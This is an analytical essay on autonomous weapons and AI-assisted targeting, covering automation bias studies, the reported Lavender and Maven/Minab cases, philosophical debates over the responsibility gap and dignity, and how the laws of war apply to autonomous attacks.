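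One cause of empty approval is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is sound. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both among roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia.

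The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with ten or seven seconds to look at a partly obscured picture. In most rounds a supposed team member then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished "extensive testing and training", and whether it was right.

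People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

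Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. The curve only partly supports this, because switching answers is not always a mistake, and an adviser is there partly to correct wrong ones. The upper end of the curve is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 officer cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the paper's statistical model puts the rate at about 8 per cent for cadets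 and 18 per cent for civilians. Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. These figures deserve less trust because they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of all rounds, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 that the paper counts.

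Kahn and colleagues conclude that training may reduce automation bias, though their design cannot prove that training made the difference. Horowitz worked on the 2023 revision of the Directive as a Pentagon official, and so has a professional stake in human judgment. The cadets were shown only ten pictures, with nothing at risk and no commander waiting. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert. A review that the paper cites found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This means that users become less likely to catch a targeting system's mistakes as the system improves and makes fewer of them.

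Distrust of an automated system can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system. Errors with the Patriot air-defence system in 2003 came mostly from too much trust in the system, and belong with the history of automated defence.

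### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal human control concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated Gaza's residents by their likelihood of belonging to an armed group and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Some of the officers said that early in the war a person spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew that about one marking in ten was wrong.

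If those figures are right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. One officer working without a break at twenty seconds a name could have gone through all 37,000 in less than nine days. The Israeli army denied the substance of the report. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of analysts making decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. This correction moves the blame from hurried analysts to the officers who set the threshold, but it does not show that anyone judged the individual cases well. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has made a real, traceable decision, but it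 concerns a population, whereas Article 36 asks for judgement about each attack. No public record establishes how long the analysts took or what else they consulted.

### Minab and the Maven system

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to help staff find and process targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army unit used it before the 2026 war with Iran to match, with about twenty people, a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in Iraq. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, citing Reuters, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

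On 28 February 2026, the war's opening day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. NOTUS reports that the American strike was a mistake, made because the target data labelled the school as a military facility. The data were reportedly out of date. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though large staffs worked in parallel and may have prepared many targets long before. A Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates is not an autonomous weapon, so the question Minab raises is about decision support.

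AI's part in the error is much less certain. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the public knows of them only through a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the internal review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary of that investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, those officials blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The partisan newsletter's headline mentions only AI. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list, or simply displayed an entry that analysts had made years earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

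Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and NOTUS repeats reports that Claude helped to orchestrate the first day's attacks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Neither statement rules out that staff trusted the system too much, since software can work as intended while its users stop checking its inputs.

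Based on the reasonably firm facts, the targeting process as a whole failed the tracking test, because children were present and no person, database or software in the chain registered them in time to stop the missiles. The process also lacked accurate information about the place, which is one of Article 36's elements. It is unclear whether the strike met the American standard, because an officer may have exercised what the department considers an appropriate level of judgment but approved the strike on the basis of a false label.

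### When approval adds only delay

Defenders of greater autonomy argue that if the approving officer sees only what the software shows, approval adds delay without improving the decision. When a missile is seconds from a ship, that delay may also kill the crew. An approver can also do less visible harm by making everyone else in the chain feel that somebody has checked.

The argument is sound but incomplete. An officer at Minab who studied an old image for ten minutes instead of ten seconds would still have relied on an old image. But the fault there lies in the information the approver had, and a force can change that. Approval adds judgement when the officer has a source of information outside the system that proposes the targets, enough time to use it, and permission to refuse without harm to their career. Commanders can check whether these conditions hold by recording how often officers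 reject proposals and by planting known false targets in the queue during exercises to see who notices. An officer who has approved several hundred targets in a row and missed every planted error is not exercising control.

When these conditions can't be met, limits set in advance on target, time and area are better safeguards. Restricting a weapon to twenty minutes over empty water protects civilians more reliably than having a tired officer approve strikes. If the target is a building in a town, someone needs to look at a recent picture of it before the missile is launched.

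## Moral arguments over leaving killing to machines

Limits on time, area and target can make an autonomous weapon safer. Some philosophers think using one would be wrong however safe it became, because people would be leaving the killing to a machine. Others reply that if the machine kills fewer innocent people than soldiers do, refusing to use it is the greater wrong.

An imaginary case helps to test both views. Suppose that human crews patrolling a war zone wrongfully kill 20 people a year, some of them civilians mistaken for fighters and others soldiers who had surrendered. The army then gives the same patrols to an autonomous system that careful trials have shown will wrongfully kill 10 a year. Because the system makes different mistakes from those of a frightened nineteen-year-old, some of the people it kills would have lived under human patrols.

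### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows that the soldiers want to surrender and bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that in this case nobody could fairly face one:

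1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers do not qualify, because they could neither control nor predict what the machine chose.
3. The commander does not qualify, for the same reason.
4. The machine does not qualify, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's famous argument applies to fewer weapons than readers may assume, because he had in mind machines that learn from experience and act on something like their own beliefs and values. It doesn't cover a Harpy, which matches radio signals against a library. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

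Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are owed an explanation. Sparrow also gives a practical reason, which is that courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents, but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, including anti-personnel mines.

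Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that people already live with many technologies that can kill without anyone being at fault. If an engineer builds a bridge to the proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, the deaths are nobody's fault. A stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system morally ought to have its *tolerance level*. For a weapon, regulators would have to set this level, engineers to build to it, and commanders to stay within the stated conditions of use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if nobody failed, some wrongly targeted civilians might still die, and no one would be to blame.

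In the imaginary case, the families of the 10 may therefore receive an explanation and compensation without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller are closer to Sparrow than their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", suggests. They agree with him that such weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible.

On one view, the moral question is whether the weapon's risk is fair to the people who bear it. The weapon must expose the other side's civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Proponents compare the weapon to a dam built above a valley that floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers have reason to welcome it if that danger is smaller than the danger they faced from floods.

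Reducing the total number of expected deaths is not enough to justify a policy. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 can be expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Most people find the second policy objectionable because it puts those million people in more danger to make everyone else safer.

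The army's new system could have the same defect. Suppose 16 of the crews' 20 victims lived in a valley and 4 lived in the hills. If the machine kills 8 people in the valley and 2 in the hills, everybody is safer. If it kills 2 in the valley and 8 in the hills, perhaps because hill farmers carry tools that resemble rifles, the total is still 10 but the risk in the hills has doubled. On Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the army could then use the system only in the valley. Their second condition also seems to rule out the system everywhere if adding a human supervisor would cut the deaths from 10 to 5.

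### Whether the commander can answer for it

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Sparrow concedes that if autonomous weapons were only unpredictable, an officer launching one would accept the risk of it hitting the wrong place, as an officer firing long-range artillery does. But autonomous weapons also choose their targets, which artillery shells do not. Sparrow compares them with child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

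Simpson and Müller use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out, and so are the adults who helped. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not quite competent to do it, just as it is to let a learner drive alone. This reply works well when an army deploys a bad machine. It is weaker in the imaginary case, where the army has good evidence that the machine is more competent than its own crews, so it is hard to call the army negligent for choosing the safer option.

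Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a reply that does not depend on negligence. On this account, a commander who gives an order controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations in which the order was given, and would not occur without the order. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region therefore controls whether people there face the risk of being bombed, but not whether the drone bombs a particular truck, since in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another truck or none.

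Two examples are meant to show that this is enough. In one, a killer starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which dies, but is obviously responsible. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers after an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head may deserve no blame, but must still explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*, and thinks a commander is at least answerable for what an autonomous weapon does.

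A weakness of this solution is that the outcome Himmelreich's commander controls includes the possibility that the drone bombs nothing, so controlling it is little more than controlling the launch. Himmelreich accepts that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk and not for the particular bombing. Sparrow could reply that the relatives asked about a particular death. Still, someone who runs a lethal lottery cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that chance picked the loser. In the imaginary case, the commander has read the trial results and expects about 10 wrongful deaths a year.

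Another proposal is to assign responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This meets Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish officers for something they did not control, because the officer has volunteered. It is less clear that volunteering makes anyone guilty. If the machines kill 10 people, the families will know which general accepted responsibility, and the general may resign, but the general is no more at fault than before accepting it. A better argument for the proposal is that a general who has to accept responsibility will read the trial results more carefully.

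The other two candidates for responsibility have had less attention. Sparrow excuses programmers who were not negligent and who warned buyers of the weapon's limits. Miller (2025) instead holds politicians and commanders responsible for the harm a weapon does if they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable, and assigns part of the responsibility to designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information. Responsibility can be shared so widely that nobody feels it, which is a reason to assign duties clearly but does not show that nobody is responsible.

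Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. A machine able to suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would save no one, because it would be another soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the premise that robots cannot be fitting subjects of punishment. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and finds the whole argument incoherent. That objection would be plausible if anything that made its own decisions were responsible for them, but a guard dog decides whom to bite and is not responsible for biting. So Sparrow is right that something can make decisions without being responsible for them. However, we hold the dog's owner responsible, and Sparrow wants to resist the similar conclusion that a person is responsible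 for what the machine does.

The responsibility gap looks narrower than Sparrow claimed, because someone can nearly always answer for the decision to use the weapon. It may still be unfair to punish anyone for a particular death. Courts have their own rules about when a commander or a state is liable.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have the power of life and death over people. In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether to take that life. On this view, letting a weapon kill someone without that consideration can wrong them even if they are a lawful target.

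One moral argument against leaving killing to machines depends on three claims: that taking a life is acceptable only if whoever decides to take it can grasp what a life is, that no machine can grasp this, and that whoever launches an autonomous weapon has not decided about the particular person who dies.

Miller supports the second claim, writing that AI systems have no consciousness, care about nothing and cannot recognise innocence or mercy, so at best they follow physical stand-ins for moral ideas. One of Miller's examples is a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and have no one close to them. Some philosophers of mind would say that a future machine might understand more than this. But the second claim cannot support the argument on its own, so the argument depends on the third. A bullet does not understand anything either, and nobody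 thinks that a rifle violates dignity for that reason, since the soldier holding it can understand.

The objection that autonomous weapons kill without anyone considering the victim also applies to some older weapons. An observer who watches a platoon through binoculars and calls in artillery has made a decision about those people. But gunners who shell a crossroads at intervals all night in case the enemy is using it don't know who is there, or whether anyone is. This involves no more thought about the victim than launching an autonomous weapon does, and arguably less, since the gunners cannot spare a passing ambulance. A mine is worse still, because it may kill someone years after the people who laid it have gone home.

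A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and consistently condemn all three. Many people already condemn mines, but condemning all three means condemning a good deal of ordinary warfare and giving up the claim that autonomy is a new kind of wrong. The defender could instead look for a difference between autonomous weapons and the others. One candidate is that a shell hits whoever is there, while an autonomous weapon sorts people by a profile and kills those who match. Many people find the sorting chilling, but it is strange to count it only against the weapon, because it could also let the weapon spare an ambulance.

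In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow found that the other objections did not rule out using autonomous weapons in constrained roles against particular kinds of target. Sparrow based the case against them on respect for the enemy, and judged that case weaker than critics had often claimed but still strong enough to support a ban. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), called the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that many people find the idea of machines killing humans grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally.

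Simpson and Müller expect people to stop feeling that being killed by a machine is an insult. They note that what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, that artillery no longer seems disrespectful, and that shoppers soon got used to self-checkout tills. They may be right, but that does not settle the moral question. People have got used to many things that were wrong, and those killed by a weapon have no chance to get used to it.

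The dignity argument also covers only some weapons. It applies fully to a sentry gun that fires at people, but not to a Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile. Tanks, ships and manned radars come in between, because the target profile describes an object but the attacker knows that there is a crew inside or beside it. It would be odd if the crew's dignity depended on whether the software had been trained on pictures of soldiers or of tanks. States that propose to ban only systems aimed at people draw a workable line, but dignity alone does not explain why it should go exactly there.

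In the imaginary case, civilians have a strong reason to prefer the machine, provided that it lowers the risk for each of them. Someone might sincerely prefer a higher risk of death at human hands, but it is hard to see why that preference should decide the matter for their neighbours. Enemy soldiers, however, benefit from halving the number of wrongful killings only if they surrender or are wounded. A soldier whom the machine may lawfully kill gains nothing from its accuracy, so the dignity complaint is strongest when it comes from such soldiers.

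### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to build an objection that would hold even if machines became good at war. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains that they were dissatisfied with existing objections partly because so many were contingent, meaning they relied on shortcomings that engineers might one day fix.

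Purves and colleagues argue against leaving killing to machines on two grounds. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which requires sensitivity to each case, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get things morally wrong even when it has all the facts. The second is that people who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons, and a machine has no reasons at all, even if it gets everything right. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every law of war but is unmoved by any moral consideration. Most people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands.

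The first part is less convincing now, because it was aimed at machines that apply rules written by people, and machine learning does not need such rules. Miller replies that a trained system still only tracks physical stand-ins for moral properties, and that very probably the two do not match reliably. That is a prediction about performance, and in the imaginary case the machine errs half as often using these stand-ins, however crude, as the crews did using judgement.

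The usual reply to the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons is that soldiers do not always do so either. According to *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), sending a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to sending ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Only ideal troops would be better than the machine in this respect. The reply is persuasive about soldiers who kill from hatred, but less so about those who hold fire out of pity when the rules would allow a shot, because the machine lacks pity as well as hatred.

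Purves and colleagues think their objection always counts against using autonomous weapons, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They say the same about driverless cars that have to choose whom to endanger in a crash. Ten lives a year seem like the kind of consideration they had in mind, so even they might approve the imaginary system.

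### Whether machines would harm fewer civilians

By contrast, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that if machines would commit fewer wrongful killings than soldiers, and nothing else outweighs that, then refusing to use them means more innocent people die. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he suggests there might even be a moral duty to use them, and compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided munitions.

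Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to expect machines to do better:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target.
- It may eventually have better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It need not share the human habit of fitting new information to what one already believes, which contributed to the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner.
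- It can combine information from more sources, and faster.
- Working beside soldiers, it could record and report their abuses.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

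These figures are disturbing, but they don't measure wrongful killings, and they cover only humans. For machines, Arkin had a prototype tested in simulation, and described this work as "baby-steps". Some writers claim that remotely piloted drones have killed fewer civilians than other methods, but others dispute the figures, and in any case those drones have human pilots.

To show that machines kill wrongfully less often than human crews, an army would need to compare the two on the same kinds of mission, in similar places, against enemies who have had time to learn how to fool both. Independent investigators would have to visit the sites and decide which deaths were wrongful. If crews killed someone wrongfully in 2 per cent of attacks and the machine in 1 per cent, a study would need about 2,300 attacks by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical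 standards. If the rates were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, it would need more than 23,000 each. An army could collect some of this evidence in exercises, or by running the software alongside human crews without letting it fire and recording what it would have attacked, but it could get the rest only by letting the machine kill people.

Human soldiers' conduct can also improve. In the survey, more than a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their superiors had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians. Clearer orders would cost much less than a robot army. Arkin's first reason supports remote control as well as autonomy, because a drone pilot in Nevada is not in danger and can also wait. Arkin answers that distance leads to "numbed killing", in which operators lose sight of the people they kill. That may be so, but an autonomous weapon should be compared with the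 best human arrangement an army could realistically adopt, which may well be a machine with a competent supervisor.

Arkin's list of motives for killing civilians includes revenge and looting, which machines would not share. It also includes genocide, collective punishment and strategic advantage, which usually come from leaders. A soldier can refuse a leader's order to kill civilians, but a machine will refuse only if its owners built it to. Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots with a right to refuse.

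Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite this work. Arkin claims that machines could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-understood situations, but "not soon and not easily". Arkin also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the Blog of the APA, adds to the case for autonomy. It argues that reliable machines would spare young soldiers psychological harm, and also guilt, because responsibility for mistakes would spread to operators, contractors and others. Sparrow would see this spreading as the problem. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) holds that refusing to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself leave a commander with "dirty hands". The word "reasonably" is important because an officer who turns down an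 unproven system has not done the same thing as one who turns down the imaginary system, whose results are known.

### What would survive a perfect machine

Suppose the system improves until it never kills anyone wrongfully. It attacks only lawful targets and recognises every surrender. Objections to delegating the killing should still apply, but objections to the system's performance should not.

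| Objection | Half as many wrongful killings | No wrongful killings |
|---|---|---|
| The machine mistakes civilians for fighters | Weaker than the same objection to human crews | Gone |
| Nobody can fairly be punished for a wrongful death | Applies to some of the 10 deaths | Almost nothing left to punish |
| The machine cannot respect the people it kills | Unchanged for lawful targets | Unchanged for lawful targets |
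| The machine cannot act for the right reasons | Stands, but may be outweighed | Stands, but is even easier to outweigh |
| Cheap, safe force makes war more likely | Stands | Stands, and may grow stronger |

The responsibility gap is hard to classify. Sparrow presents it as an objection to the kind of agent the machine is, and argues that reliability is irrelevant. A child assassin might kill the right person more dependably than a bomb would, but sending the child would still be wrong. Sparrow also wants someone to be responsible for every death, including lawful ones. But a commander who knows that the machine will attack only lawful targets can accept responsibility for those deaths much as an artillery officer does. The gap was troubling because a machine might bomb a surrendering column, and a perfect machine would never do so.

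Of these objections to the act, only dignity keeps its full force. Anyone who relies on it should be willing to say that the army ought to return to human crews and accept 20 wrongful deaths a year instead of none. Some people will say so, at least about weapons aimed at people. Those who won't are probably worried about error, and should say what error rate they would accept.

The last row of the table concerns the decision to go to war, rather than the act of killing or the machine's accuracy. An army that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war too readily, because it needs less public consent and has no troops who might refuse to fight. Simpson and Müller list this among the questions that their conditions leave open. If the imaginary system halves the wrongful deaths per patrol, but its owners send out three times as many patrols because they no longer worry about casualties, the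 yearly total rises from 20 to 30. A perfect machine would keep that total at zero, but it could still be used in a war that nobody should have started.

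## Whether autonomous attacks can satisfy the laws of war

The laws of war allow imperfect weapons. They tolerate some civilian deaths, and a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake commits no crime. Lawyers ask whether the people behind an autonomous attack made the judgements that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions require. The fullest statement of the three rules is in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States has not joined it but accepts the core of all three rules as binding custom.

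Suppose that at 14:00 a crew releases a loitering munition over ten kilometres of road, where enemy armoured troop carriers are advancing on a bridge. The munition can circle for two hours and will dive onto anything that matches the shape and heat of that type of carrier. The crew cannot recall it. Intelligence staff have warned that a convoy of buses evacuating a nearby town may reach the road at about 15:00.

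### When the attack begins

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". That leaves open whether this attack begins at 14:00 or when the munition selects a vehicle, perhaps at 15:10. If it begins at 15:10, no person is making a decision when the rules start to apply.

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated. It points out that the Weapons Convention's amended protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it. Boulanin and colleagues agree, because once activated the weapon directly endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. They acknowledge that some lawyers date the attack from when the weapon detects or selects a target.

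The ICRC also treats each engagement as a separate attack, even when several follow from one launch. On this reading, a commander cannot approve a long search as a single attack. If a munition is launched at 14:00 to search until 16:00, the commander must be satisfied at launch that every strike it might make would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Not all states have accepted this interpretation, but it has the merit that somebody always has a duty to judge whether each strike would be lawful.

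### Distinction

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A troop carrier contributes by its nature. A bus does so only while it is carrying troops or being put to some other military use, and it may go back to carrying civilians after the weapon is launched. The ICRC would therefore confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

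The crew therefore has to know at 14:00 what else on that road could match the profile. The ICRC regards the release as an indiscriminate attack if a bus with a hot engine might match it, or if the crew does not know what could trigger a strike. On that reasoning, the release would be unlawful even if the munition hit a troop carrier.

Even when the chosen target is military by nature, a weapon can mistake a protected vehicle for it. The law protects military ambulances, but armies build them on the hulls of troop carriers, as the United States did with its M113. A red cross painted on the side barely changes a vehicle's outline or heat. The weapon's crew needs either a sensor that can detect the emblem or good information about which vehicles the enemy has on the road.

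Recognising protected people is much harder. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Canada and the United States are among the states that interpret it as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium interpret it as surrender. Software could therefore recognise the flag correctly and still not determine what the law requires next.

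### Proportionality

Distinction concerns what the target is. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. These have no common unit, and in an autonomous attack both change after launch.

The harm depends mainly on the buses. Suppose the crew puts the chance of the convoy arriving before 16:00 at 30 per cent. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that a bus will be beside the troop carrier when the munition strikes, and the blast would then kill ten people. The strike therefore has a 6 per cent chance of killing ten civilians and a 94 per cent chance of killing none. The average is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.6 deaths. Few commanders would call that average excessive for stopping an armoured vehicle on its way to a vital bridge, but it does not show that the strike could kill ten people.

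It is unclear which of these descriptions the commander should use. The Protocol prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, and a lawyer could argue that those words refer to the average harm. The ICRC requires every possible strike to comply, so the commander would have to ask whether the harm from the strike beside the bus would be excessive. The intelligence warning makes that strike foreseeable. The ICRC's test is demanding, but averaging is worse, because a commander could make an unacceptable strike look acceptable by adding many hours when the road is probably empty.

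The advantage changes as well. At 14:05 the troop carriers are threatening the bridge, and destroying one might save the soldiers defending it. By 15:10 the bridge may have fallen or the column may have turned back, so destroying the same vehicle might achieve little. A strike that would have been proportionate at 14:05 could then be disproportionate, although the target looks the same. A better camera would help the munition detect the buses, but it would not reveal what had happened at the bridge. Proportionality is therefore the hardest of the three rules for an autonomous weapon to satisfy.

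States also disagree about how much of a battle to count when measuring the military advantage of an attack. Ten of them, including Britain, France and Germany, consider the attack "as a whole", as does the United States. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to one concerted operation with defined limits, such as several munitions sent against the radars of a single air-defence system. The crew in the example could therefore count the value of halting the column when judging a strike on one carrier. If the crew had sent the munition to look for any carrier anywhere, it would have to justify each strike separately.

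It is also unclear how software could learn to judge proportionality. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who notes that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, while the legal terms seem vague by design. Lawyers have no agreed collection of past strikes marked "excessive" and "not excessive". Current language models can write fluent proportionality assessments, but without such a collection nobody can measure how often they are right.

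### Precautions

The rule on precautions applies before the launch and for as long as people can still affect the outcome. It is the easiest of the three to turn into instructions. At 14:00 the crew could set the munition to destroy itself at 14:45. This would cut the search time by more than half, but the column is already on the road and the buses are not due until 15:00. If that setting is available and would still allow the munition to do its job, the rule probably requires the crew to use it.

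The rule may require attackers to use a different weapon. In the ICRC's view, if attackers could feasibly have used a weapon that a person could call off, they cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians by saying that theirs was too fast to stop or out of contact. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under fire with only one type of munition has fewer options than a headquarters with a day to plan.

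Now suppose that at 14:50 a scout reports the buses approaching. The crew now has a duty to call off the unlawful attack but no way to do so. As Jensen observes, people have never been able to call back a shell or a thrown rock, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or so, which leaves little time for a convoy to arrive. The crew made its mistake at 14:00, when it chose a two-hour flight that nobody could interrupt.

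### Whether the law requires human control

The ICRC argues that the law requires a person to make each legal judgement about an attack, even if only in advance. It reasons that states and armed groups can act only through people, and that the Protocol addresses important duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, people must therefore judge both the attack and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. The ICRC concludes that users need strict limits on targets, time and place to be able to make these judgements, though not that existing law bans all autonomous weapons.

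Jensen, an American law professor, thinks that a fixation on the amount of human control "erroneously disregards the most important question", which is whether autonomous weapons can select and attack targets lawfully. Jensen argues that Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires an analysis, not a human judgement, so a machine could lawfully carry it out if it did so at least as well as a person. The standard, in Jensen's view, should be the "best application possible" rather than the best "humanly possible". Jensen still insists that an autonomous weapon must be able to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that states must review it rigorously, so the argument does not justify using whatever weapons exist today.

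Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, similarly argued in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not be "an end in itself".

Jensen's textual argument has some force. The phrase "those who plan or decide" identifies who has the duty, but does not require them to do all the reasoning themselves. Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof in which an F-16 pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot has not gathered the intelligence or analysed the law, and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Nobody thinks this makes the attack unlawful. However, a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already examined the target, so the example shows that several people can share the judgement but does not show that an attack would be lawful if no person made it.

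Jensen's position also has an internal difficulty. Jensen answers the complaint that nobody would be accountable by relying on the commanders who send the weapon and the officials who approve it. But a commander who must do "everything feasible" to verify a target can't discharge that duty by switching on a machine without considering whether it can verify targets at that place and time. That is a human judgement about a particular context, which is most of what the ICRC asks for.

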